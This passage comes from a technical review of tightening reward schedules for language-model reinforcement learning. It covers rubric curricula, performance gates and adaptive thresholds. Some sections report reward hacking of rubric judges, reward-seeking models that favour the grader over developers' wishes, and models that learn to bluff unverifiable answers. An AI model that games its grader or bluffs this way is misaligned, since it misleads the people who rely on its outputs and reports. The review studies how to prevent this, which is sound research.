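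The difference between the two pairwise runs may also reflect more than timing. In ordinary rubric training, the judge applies the whole rubric at once, while under the schedule it applies one criterion at a time. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, if thirteen criteria count equally and the comparisons are close, a single overall verdict provides 1/169 as much statistical information about any one criterion as a separate verdict would. Judging all thirteen criteria separately from the first step might therefore produce some of the same gains without a schedule, but the paper reports no such run.

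Results from random orders suggest that criteria don't need to be introduced from easy to hard. The main schedule moves from basic requirements to subtler ones, but two random orders beat it on FictionBench and the third tied it. The third also matched it exactly on LechMazur, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. On Creative Writing, ranking the three random orders by Elo gives the reverse of ranking them by win rate, so small differences on either measure are hard to trust.

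Changing the criteria during training may therefore matter more than the order in which they are added. Randomly dropping criteria, which changes the reward without making it stricter over time, raised the FictionBench win rate by 8.2 points over the fixed rubric but lowered the Creative Writing win rate by 5.7. Lan and colleagues also improved on a fixed average by rotating through classes of criteria. But all three random orders went from one criterion to thirteen, so they don't show that making the reward stricter is unnecessary. A run that starts with thirteen criteria and removes one every 100 steps would test whether it is.

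The schedule has a clearer effect on health questions. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Motwani and colleagues used thirteen general criteria, adding one every 50 steps in no particular order of difficulty. HealthBench's consensus subset contains only criteria that several medical professionals have confirmed.

| Training | Improvement, full test | Improvement, consensus subset |
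|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric written for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Schedule, separate scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Schedule, pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

In medicine, the schedule provides most of the gain and pairwise comparison adds little, the reverse of the result for fiction. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score a medical criterion on its own, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. Whether a story has a clear plot is more subjective, so direct comparison helps more. This doesn't explain why the schedule matters more in medicine.

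### Raising the weight of hard criteria

In *RuCL*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add criteria in two groups, and the policy's performance determines when the second group starts to count. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on problems with known answers. To build the rubric, another model proposed 20 criteria, and the policy attempted 2,000 problems before training. Six of the criteria applied to nearly every problem, and the policy often met four of them, such as identifying the relevant part of an image. It less often met the other two, which were reasoning without gaps and supporting each inference with visual evidence.

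The reward is

r = 0.7a + 0.3[(1 − λ)E + λH],

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E and H are the shares of the easy and hard criteria that the response meets. The weight λ stays at 0 until the average of E has been at least 0.9 for 20 steps in a row. It then rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum. A correct response that meets all the easy criteria and neither hard one earns 1 at first. If λ reaches 0.5, the same response earns 0.85.

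Chen and colleagues delay the hard criteria because, they argue, rarely earned rewards are noisy. If the policy meets a criterion with probability p, the reward's standard deviation divided by its average is √(1/p − 1), which is 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 3 at p = 0.1. But under GRPO, a criterion that 10% of responses meet separates them as often as one that 90% meet, so the formula doesn't show that the policy learns more from easy criteria. By the time the hard criteria start to count, nearly all responses already meet the easy ones.

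The experiments give the schedule some support.

| Reward | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 57.1 |
| Answers plus all six criteria, equally weighted | 57.6 |
| Answers plus schedule, λ rising in a straight line | 58.4 |
| Answers plus schedule, λ rising along an S-shaped curve | 60.1 |

About half of the 2.5-point advantage over equal weights comes from one benchmark, which tests counting. The reported result for equal weights may also be too low. Its three scores on general benchmarks average 60.85, but the paper gives their average as 59.29. If the same mistake affects the overall average, the correct figure is 58.2, almost the same as for the straight-line schedule.

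Chen and colleagues think the S-shaped curve did best because it reaches its maximum sooner, which leaves more time to train with the hard criteria at full weight. If that is right, a fixed reward that gives the hard criteria full weight from the start might do as well or better, so the missing comparison with such a reward is important. They did find that moving on to the hard criteria too soon can hurt. The average fell to 57.8 when the easy criteria had to stay above 0.9 for only 10 steps instead of 20.

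### Writing criteria during training

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) let a language model write new criteria throughout training, so they did not have to choose them all beforehand by guessing what the policy would find difficult. The policy is an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations.

Before training, the method searches the web for each question and uses the results to write initial criteria, which it keeps throughout. At every training step, another model compares the policy's answers and proposes new criteria. Some describe strengths or newly found facts that only certain answers include. Others describe bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The method then deletes any added criteria on which all answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those whose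 scores have the highest standard deviation.

Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised the agent's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This compares the agent before and after training, so fixed rubrics might have produced some or all of the same gain. When Tian and colleagues adapted the method to video scripts, the method scored 70.4, below the 72.0 of fixed rubrics. The adaptation may not have suited the method, but the result shows that new criteria don't automatically improve training.

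Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, go further and train the model that writes the rubrics. It shares most of its parameters with the policy. For each medical question, the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely it spreads the answers' scores
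- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric
- how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one

The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The HealthBench column shows the average share of available points earned on hard medical questions. The FollowBench column, from a test unrelated to medicine, shows the share of instructions for which a response meets every constraint.

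| Training | HealthBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 47.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 32.5% |
| Trained generator | 36.6% | 53.9% |
| Trained generator, no reference rubrics | 34.0% | 34.5% |

Fixed rubrics improved medical answers but worsened instruction following, while the trained generator improved both. The generator's advantage was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 42.3% on HealthBench with the generator and 38.3% with fixed rubrics. Each figure comes from one training run. A frozen generator also beat the fixed reference rubrics, though by less, so part of the gain comes from replacing those rubrics and the rest from adapting the new ones as the policy learns.

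### Which schedules become stricter

Adding a criterion while keeping the old ones makes a reward stricter in the sense defined earlier. Replacing a criterion usually doesn't, because a response that failed the old one may now earn full marks. If the shop replaced its word limit with a requirement for a warm tone, a long, warm description that begins with "Built" would rise from half to full marks.

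| Method | What happens to the criteria | Does the reward become stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Adds one at a time and keeps the rest | Yes, for full marks, but early criteria lose most of their weight |
| Chen and colleagues | Starts counting two hard criteria | Yes, when they first count; then weight moves from easy to hard |
| Tian and colleagues | Replaces saturated ones | Only for the kind of responses the policy currently writes |
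| Shao and colleagues | Keeps an initial set and exchanges the others | Not necessarily |
| Ding and colleagues | Writes new rubrics for every question | Not necessarily |

Because the first row loses weight during training, a story that loses to all seven others on following the prompt but wins every other comparison earns 0 at the start and 0.96 at the end. Full marks become harder to reach, but ignoring the prompt reduces the reward much less. This could help explain why the schedule does not improve the LechMazur score.

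When Tian and colleagues replace a saturated criterion, every script in the current group already has full marks on it, so the change can only lower a script's score or leave it the same. Only scripts that fail the old criterion can score higher after the change, and the policy rarely produces those by then.

The methods that write criteria continuously are better described as tracking the policy's level. Scores on a pass-or-fail criterion are most spread out when half the responses pass, so selecting or rewarding criteria for their spread favors harder ones when most responses pass and easier ones when most fail. If the policy keeps improving, the criteria should get harder on average, but the method doesn't require this. Ding and colleagues also train for only one pass through the data, so no question is repeated with a stricter rubric.

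### Whether new criteria prevent gaming

Developers also change criteria to prevent gaming, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied gaming of fixed rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the judge's verdicts.

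Some of the gaming exploited the judge's mistakes. Early in training with the weak judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge newly counted as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted responses that met only part of a compound requirement, treated implied points as stated, or accepted points that were only roughly on the right topic. The mix hardly changed during training or between the two judges. The same judge would probably make the same mistakes on new criteria, many of which are compound. For instance, the plot criterion of Motwani and colleagues combines logical consistency, cause and effect, and smooth transitions.

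A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. After the policy had trained with the strong judge in medicine, the three leading models chose its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

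Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded something an answer should contain. Only 8.6% went to avoiding undesirable content or checking that claims were true. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell slightly for things to avoid. A policy can do well under such a rubric by writing long answers that mention everything. The evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on rebalanced or changing rubrics.

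Adding things to include would presumably make this imbalance worse. Criteria about observed flaws are more promising, since a developer can't list every flaw in advance but can notice the ones a policy develops. The results for video scripts fit this idea. Criteria about flaws gained 3.8 points over fixed rubrics, compared with 2.0 for criteria about qualities. In 60 blind comparisons of whole scripts, raters preferred the flaw-based version 38 times and the fixed-rubric version 13 times, with no clear winner in the other nine. The raters judged overall quality, so the gains were not limited to matching the wording of a rubric.

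New criteria can also create new weaknesses, especially when a method selects the criteria whose scores vary most across responses. Suppose 90% of responses meet one criterion, which the judge applies perfectly, while the judge passes or fails responses on another at random with equal probability. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the reliable criterion and 0.5 for the random one, so the method would favor the random one.

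In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) filter out irrelevant criteria in mathematics. They count a criterion about the reasoning only if some responses meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. This removes many irrelevant criteria, but some can still pass by chance when the group of responses is small. For example, if four of eight answers are correct and a criterion passes four of the eight at random, it has a 24% chance of getting through the filter. The filter also needs a correct answer to compare with, which open-ended writing doesn't have.

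A reference rubric can partly take the place of a correct answer. Without one, Ding and colleagues' generator still produced good HealthBench results, but the policy's score on a different medical test fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%, and its FollowBench score also fell. Ding and colleagues warn that a generator may drift towards narrow criteria and that a policy may learn to exploit the generator's quirks.

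Motwani and colleagues offer a formula for when a judge's preferences improve a policy. For a small update of size β, the expected gain in true quality is approximately

(β/2) · μ · ν.

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two sampled responses. The judge's skill, ν, is how much more often than chance the judge prefers the better response, with larger differences in quality counting for more. Progress stops if all responses become equally good or if the judge can't tell which is better. If the judge tends to prefer the worse response, ν is negative and training lowers quality.

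When several criteria count, the formula uses the weighted average of the judge's skill on each. If a schedule gives half the weight to the newest criterion, a single bad one can therefore stop quality from improving until the next is added. This happens when the judge's preferences on the newest criterion are as misleading as its preferences on the older ones are helpful, so the two halves cancel. The same weighting limits the damage from an older criterion that the policy has learned to exploit, because that criterion's weight shrinks with every addition.

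### Whether a changing grader favors reward-seeking

Changing the criteria might teach a policy to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. That strategy would help under any criteria, whereas a habit such as writing long answers helps only while the criteria favor length. If training strengthens the strategy, a schedule could prevent such habits but encourage a more general kind of gaming.

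Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can have this effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

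Applying either result to tightening schedules assumes that changing the criteria has an effect similar to varying the training environments, and there are reasons to doubt this. The policies in these experiments see the prompt but not the rubric, so they cannot directly tell which criteria currently count. At most, they could learn to guess what graders tend to like. Fixed rubrics can also be highly varied. Those that Mahmoud and colleagues examined have about 26 criteria written separately for each prompt, so a schedule may add little to the variety a policy already encounters.

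The concern that changing criteria encourage reward-seeking is probably greater for methods that keep introducing new rubrics than for those that keep old criteria, because earlier habits still earn reward under the old criteria. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with changing criteria and another with fixed ones, then applying the procedure of Højmark and colleagues to both. If the concern is correct, the first copy should side with its grader more often.

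## When to tighten, and how fast

A schedule that tightens at the wrong time can do worse than a fixed reward, as may have happened to the small model in *Planner-R1*. Tightening too early leaves most groups without a learning signal, and if tightening comes too late, the policy may rarely sample a complete response.

Developers can tighten the criteria at a training step chosen in advance, tighten them once the policy passes a performance test, or keep adjusting the strictness so that the average reward stays near a target.

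### Fixed steps and performance gates

A fixed step count is the simplest trigger. Motwani and colleagues chose their interval of 100 steps from pilot runs, and Tool Zero's sigmoid is centred on step 25. These numbers depend on the model, the data and the learning rate, so a developer may have to find them again for each new run.

A performance gate tightens the criteria when the policy meets a condition, rather than after a set number of steps. In *RuCL*, for example, the hard criteria start to count once the policy reliably scores at least 0.9 on the easy ones. A weaker model may never reach an absolute level like 0.9. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, set the level relative to the model's own performance. They train a model on conversations in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. The model first practises on whole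 problems, which gives a baseline reward. The number of pieces then grows by one whenever the recent average reward reaches a set fraction of that baseline. If the baseline were 0.8 and the fraction 0.75, the model would advance at 0.6. This gate lengthens the conversations without changing the reward, but the same rule could determine when to tighten reward criteria.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared fixed steps with gates on simulated robots. Their reward is

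r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour,

where r_task measures progress on the task and r_behaviour rewards qualities such as smooth movement. Under the full reward, a robot can score well on behaviour by hardly moving and never discover how to do the task. They therefore start with w = 0 and raise it to its target value later. A jerky movement that completes the task earns full marks at first and less afterwards, so the reward tightens. On four manipulation tasks with a target of 0.25, average success was 97.6% with the schedule and 62.1% with the full reward from the start. With a target of 0.75, both approaches ended near zero.

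They tried six triggers on a subset of the tasks. Three switched the reward after a fixed number of steps: 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000. The other three switched it when the estimated value of the robot's actions passed a threshold, when the average task reward reached half its maximum, or when the task reward stopped rising. Five of the six led to similar results. The switch after 250,000 steps did worse, but still beat training on the full reward throughout. The first stage had to be long enough for the robot to learn the task, but the exact timing of the switch after that made little difference.

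The two gates with absolute thresholds never opened for a simulated swimming fish, so the fish trained on the task reward alone throughout. The third gate instead fits a line to the recent task reward and opens when the slope is close to zero and the reward is at least 1.5 times that of random actions. Without the second condition, the gate could open during the flat stretch before learning begins.

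### Keeping the average reward near a target

The third kind of trigger has no separate stages. In *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) train a model to plan a robot's path through a crowd. A path earns one reward if it ends within a certain distance of the goal and another if it keeps at least a certain distance from other people. For every batch of training examples, the method adjusts these distances so that about half of the paths earn each reward.

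For each reward, the algorithm starts from a standard threshold ε and counts the paths in the batch that earn the reward. If the count is close enough to half of them, it stops. Otherwise it tries ε(1 + α), where α is a small step size, and switches to ε(1 − α) if the first change moves the count further from half. It repeats this with smaller and smaller steps until the count is close enough or it runs out of attempts.

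Suppose that early in training only two of eight paths end within 20 cm of the goal. The algorithm might widen the threshold to 40 cm so that four paths qualify. Later, when six of eight end within 20 cm, it might narrow the threshold to 13 cm. A path that ends 30 cm from the goal would earn the reward in the first batch but not in the second. If the planner got worse, the threshold would loosen again. The method therefore resembles the percentile schedule that taught rats to press a lever, and as with that schedule, the average reward can't be used to measure progress.

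When the reward covered only avoiding collisions, the adjusted threshold lowered the collision rate from 2.32% to 1.46% and raised the share of paths that reached their goal from 43.0% to 44.9%. With a smoother measure of collision risk as the reward, collisions fell from 2.16% to 1.79%, and the share of paths that reached their goal hardly changed. The planner had already learned from recorded paths, and few of its paths caused collisions, so the adjustment presumably demanded larger distances from the start. A stricter fixed distance might have produced the same gain. Lee and colleagues did not test one for collisions, but when they rewarded only reaching the goal, stricter fixed thresholds worked better than looser ones.

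Applying this method to GRPO would require adjusting the threshold separately for each prompt or kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues compare each path with the average of the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If every response succeeds on half the prompts in a batch and every response fails on the other half, the average reward is one half, but GRPO gets no learning signal because all responses to the same prompt receive the same reward.

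### A safe bluff against an honest attempt

None of these triggers is backed by a theory of when the policy is ready for stricter criteria. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a condition for one kind of task, where a model can either give an answer that nobody checks or attempt one that a program can verify.

The motivating case is a model that judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm this. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they can reveal bugs but can't prove that none remain. If the reward is based on tests, the model is therefore rewarded for wrongly answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug, even if it was only guessing.

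Bottman and Oblomkov study this under controlled conditions, using logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle consists of facts, rules and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3. If the goal is p4, the right answer is "derivable", and the chain of rules is the proof. If the last rule instead derives p4 from p6, which can't be derived, the right answer is "underivable". The model supports this answer with a closure, a list of everything that does follow (here p1, p2 and p3) and the reason for each item. A program checks that the list is complete and doesn't contain the goal.

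| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b |
| "Underivable" with a valid closure | r |
| "Underivable" with an invalid closure | 0 |

A program can check both proved and unproved answers, so the reward for unproved answers could be zero. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately set it to b so that "derivable" stands in for "correct", which can't be checked.

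On an underivable puzzle, a bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's closures pass the check, so it earns pr on average. If k of the n responses in a group bluff and the rest make honest attempts, the expected advantages are

A_bluff = ((n − k)/n)(b − pr) and A_attempt = (k/n)(pr − b).

Both change sign at pr/b = 1. Training favours honest attempts above that value and bluffs below it. For example, with b = 0.6 and p = 0.77, the reward for a valid closure must exceed 0.78 for training to favour honest attempts. These formulas, like the experiments, leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Including it would move the threshold (to r = b in one of the models), so developers can't apply the condition unchanged to ordinary GRPO.

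The condition predicted the outcomes fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven settings: four with Datalog, two with models that judge programs, and one in which a model could answer "I don't know" to mathematics problems. They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles (or buggy programs) for which the model gave the honest answer, and called a run collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. In ten of the collapsed models, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's activations before training still separated derivable from underivable puzzles, which suggests that the collapsed models could still tell them apart.

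### Why the condition shifts during training

The checker rewards only valid closures, so the model gets better at writing them with practice. This raises its success rate, and therefore pr/b, although the payoffs stay the same. Below the threshold, this creates the race in the paper's title. Bluffs crowd out honest attempts while the remaining honest attempts improve, and honest attempts become more common again if they improve enough before they disappear.

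Before training, p was 0.77 for a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles with proofs two levels deep. In four runs that started with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell to lows of 6–48% and returned to 68–85% by step 160. Meanwhile, p rose to 0.86–0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. Every run that started at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed.

To confirm that improvement was the cause, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave "underivable" answers a reward of r with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better closures no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while the model stayed honest or recovered in five of the nine checker runs.

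Derivable puzzles also affect the condition. On those, "derivable" is the right answer, and learning to give it makes the model more likely to say "derivable" on underivable puzzles too. The full condition for an update to increase honesty is therefore

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · (W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward puzzles for which the model still gives both answers, s is the strength of the spillover from derivable to underivable puzzles, and c is how much less reward the wrong answer gets on a derivable puzzle. W_o and W_t are sums of h(1 − h) over the derivable and the underivable puzzles, where h is the probability that the model answers "underivable". Once the model answers nearly all derivable puzzles the same way, h(1 − h) is close to zero for them, their groups give almost no training signal, and κ falls almost to zero.

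In the two-level puzzles, 1 + κ began at about 3.7. In runs with pr/b between 1.07 and 1.6, it fell to p̃r/b within 11 to 18 steps. At the lower ratios, 1.07 and 1.25, honesty first dropped from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. A gate that reacted to this early dip would have intervened when honesty was about to recover on its own.

### Generous, then cut

A model that starts below the threshold could therefore train first at a payoff ratio that favours honesty and switch to the lower ratio once it has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov call this schedule "generous, then cut":

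1. Train with the checker at payoffs for which pr/b is greater than 1.
2. Measure the new success rate, and cut the payoff ratio r/b to its target once success rate times target ratio is greater than 1.

They tested it most thoroughly on puzzles with proofs three levels deep, at a final ratio r/b of 1.39. The generous phase lasted 200 steps, during which any valid proof or closure received a reward of 1 and everything else received 0.

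| | Final ratio from the start | Generous, then cut |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when training at the final ratio begins | 66% | 77% |
| Success rate times r/b | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Lowest honesty in each of three runs | 4–15% | 67–80% |
| Honesty after 160 steps at the final ratio | 20–47% | 78–82% |

At the final ratio, the scheduled runs stayed at least 67% honest, while runs trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15% and ended no higher than 47%. Before the second group finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each run in it had only a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps.

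However, the scheduled runs had the advantage of 200 more training steps. By the end, the unscheduled runs had reached success rates of 76–78%, as high as those of the scheduled runs at the cut, and their honesty was still rising. They might have narrowed the gap with the same total number of steps. The three scheduled runs also all started from the same model, so they provide little evidence about how much the generous phase itself varies.

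On the easier puzzles, one run trained for 100 steps at a pr/b of 3.0 before the cut to 0.95. The model's success rate had risen to 0.866 by then, so its actual ratio after the cut was 1.06, and its honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. When the lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase, the success rate stayed at 0.76 and the ratio after the cut was 0.93. Honesty fell to 29% before ending at 83%. The second step of the recipe may therefore be stricter than necessary, although on the harder puzzles, a similar cut to 0.93 left a model at 38% honesty after 100 steps.

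The reward can also be too generous, because the push towards the honest answer spreads to cases where that answer is wrong. In the program-checking task, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that a pr/b above about 2.2 would make the models call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training, but at a ratio of 3 they recognised only 45% and 52%.

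Unlike the tightening in most schedules, the cut changes the rewards and leaves the checker the same. A closure has to pass the same test as before but earns less relative to a bluff, so the model must succeed more often for honesty to earn more than bluffing. In the run on the easier puzzles, a bluff earned 26% as much as a valid closure during the generous phase and 81% as much after the cut. On the harder puzzles, it went from nothing to 72%. The reward therefore became more lenient toward answers that fall short of full marks, and on the harder puzzles it was all-or-nothing during the generous phase. The experiments support waiting for the success rate to rise before reducing the advantage of honesty, but they do not support starting with partial credit.

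The same comparison between a safe option and a risky one applies to partial credit. Suppose a boot description must be short, be warm and begin with "Built". The policy can reliably meet the first and last requirements with a cold description. If it tries for warmth, it meets all three with probability p, but otherwise runs too long and meets only one. Under partial credit, trying for warmth earns a higher average reward only if p is above 50%. If the designer cubes the score, 27% is enough, and under an all-or-nothing reward, any success rate above zero is enough. Tightening therefore makes the attempt more attractive at every stage of training. The remaining reason to delay it is that the policy may succeed too rarely for most groups to contain a description that meets all three requirements.

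### Abrupt and gradual changes

A developer can change the reward in one step or gradually. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) tried both while training small models to use software tools. Their standard reward gives 0 or 1 for the required format and between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the tool call.

The two-stage version gives correctness a range of only −1 to 1 for the first 30 steps. It then restores the full range and halves the reward for format. The gradual version starts with equal ranges for the two parts and changes them in a straight line over the whole of training:

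format from −(2 − q) to 2 − q, correctness from −(2 + q) to 2 + q,

where q rises from 0 to 1. The table shows how much of the full reward a well-formatted but completely wrong call earns, followed by each model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Reward | Wrong call in the right format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 14% | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
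| More weight on format, fixed | 33% | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
| Two-stage | 33%, then 8% | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Gradual | 50%, falling to 25% | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |

Compared with the standard reward, the two-stage switch lowered accuracy in all three models, while the gradual change raised it in two and lowered it slightly in the third. The two-stage switch hurt the smallest model most. That model still wrote simple calls as well as before, but when no available tool fitted the request, it detected this in 11% of cases, down from 56%.

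Qian and colleagues conclude that abrupt shifts may disturb training. But the two schedules also begin and end at different weights, so the results don't isolate the effect of speed. The two-stage runs scored within about a point of those that kept the first stage's weights throughout, which suggests the switch had little effect. Too much initial weight on format can't fully explain the difference between the schedules either, because the gradual schedule starts with even more. A better test would move between the same two rewards at different speeds and repeat each run several times.

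The robot study comes closer to such a test. After the first stage, Freitag and colleagues raised w to 0.5 either instantly or over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps, following a straight line or a cosine curve, which starts and ends gently. All the transitions performed similarly, though longer ones tended to do slightly better. They had expected an instant switch might destabilize training, because the robot relies on a network that estimates future rewards, and a new reward makes those estimates wrong. GRPO has no such network, so this explanation can't account for the larger effect in *ToolRL*. But the robots' training data stored the two parts of the reward separately, which helped protect training because the method could rescore old experience under the new reward and keep learning from it. GRPO normally discards old responses.

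Speed aside, Qian and colleagues also tested how strict the correctness score should be when it stays the same throughout training.

| What earns credit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each matching tool name, parameter name and value | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Complete sets of names, and each matching value | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| Complete sets of tool names, and calls whose parameters and values all match | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
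| Only an exact match of everything | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

The most lenient score worked best for all three models, and the exact-match rule lowered the two weaker models' results by 8 to 9 points. This supports the premise that strict scoring from the start can slow learning. To beat lenient scoring, a schedule that ends in exact matching would have to make up those points and then gain more. None of the runs switched from lenient scoring to exact matching.

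A tightening target can also make a poor criterion worse. In another test, Qian and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning up to a target length. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% with a fixed target and to 28.5% with a target that doubled during training. The rising target was also worse than the fixed one in the other two models, but by less than two percentage points.

### One pace for different tasks

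A single schedule for all training prompts assumes that the policy becomes ready for stricter scoring on all of them at about the same time. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how this assumption can fail. They keep the reward fixed and vary the help a robot receives at the start of an attempt. For example, a robot learning to lift an object may begin with the object already in its grip, then practise from earlier and earlier positions until it can do the whole task.

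The proof needs only two tasks, A and B, and two kinds of practice, assisted and unassisted. The robot makes K + 1 attempts at each task, where K is greater than 1. By assumption, it masters A only if at least one attempt is assisted and at least K are unassisted, and B only if at least K are assisted and at least one is unassisted. Since each task gets K + 1 attempts, A requires exactly one assisted attempt and B exactly K. A schedule that gives both tasks the same number of assisted attempts therefore fails on at least one of them, while separate schedules can succeed on both. With K = 4, the robot should lose its help after one attempt at A and after four at B.

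The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how common they are. It also rules out only schedules that keep the two tasks in step, so a method that always mixes assisted and unassisted attempts might avoid the problem. In experiments with two robot tasks, pushing an object and placing one on a shelf, the robot never learned the shelf task under a shared schedule with five levels of help, but reached 62% success under separate schedules. With nine levels and longer training, it reached 89% under the shared schedule and 84% under separate ones, in two runs each. Smaller steps can therefore reduce the need for separate schedules.

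The separate schedules can either reduce or increase the robot's help, depending on its recent success on each task. The robot gets less help if success reaches 80% and more if it falls to 15%. If neither happens for some time, the robot tries one harder level anyway. A version that could only reduce help, lacked these occasional trials, and chose tasks at random reached 31% on the shelf task. Letting it also increase help raised this only to 37%, so much of the final gain appears to come from the occasional trials and the non-random choice of tasks.

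An average success rate can hide prompts that aren't ready for a stricter reward. Suppose that under an all-or-nothing reward, a policy succeeds on 50% of its attempts at one kind of instruction and 0.1% at another. The 25% average seems high enough to tighten the reward, but fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts at the second kind would contain a success. A separate gate for each kind would keep partial credit for the second and remove it for the first. The proof doesn't carry over as directly, because nobody has shown that language-model prompts have incompatible needs for lenient and strict scoring. A gate for each prompt would also need enough data. Aphale and Singh require at least 15 attempts at a level before changing it, or about two groups of eight, and language-model training may use each prompt only a few times.

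### Going too far

A gate that detects the end of progress at one level doesn't predict whether the next level will help. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, found a case in which the next level did harm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, changing the difficulty of the problems but not the scoring rule. At each stage, the model learned only from problems for which its current number of correct answers in eight attempts fell within a set range. The range began at five to seven and fell in four steps to one to three.

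Every 50 updates, they tested the model on 128 separate problems of the current difficulty. If two tests in a row showed no clear improvement over the best result so far, they returned to the best version of the model and moved to the next stage. The table shows accuracy on the standard test, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
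| Three to five correct out of eight throughout | 64.5% |
| Staged, after the stage with two to four correct | 65.9% |
| Staged, 100 updates into the stage with one to three correct | 64.1% |

In all three runs, moving from medium to moderately hard problems brought a small gain, and the last increase in difficulty more than erased it. Groups that give no training signal can't explain the decline, because the method selected only problems with both right and wrong answers in the group. The signal is weaker when one answer in eight is right than when four are, but it doesn't disappear. Progress had already stalled before the last increase, since another 100 updates at the previous difficulty had brought no clear improvement on the 128 separate problems.

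Stricter scoring makes successes rarer, as harder problems do, so a similar limit is plausible. If so, a plateau under the current rule is a reason to try a stricter one, but the stricter rule may not help. Developers can limit the risk as Li and colleagues do, by saving the model before each change and judging the next stage on a test whose scoring stays the same. However, the loss may differ in size from the loss seen with harder problems. A harder problem requires a different answer, while a stricter reward also withdraws credit from answers the policy already gives. Withdrawing that credit could help the policy leave a partial solution, or it could remove the only signal the policy was learning from.

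## Fixed rewards that tackle the same problem

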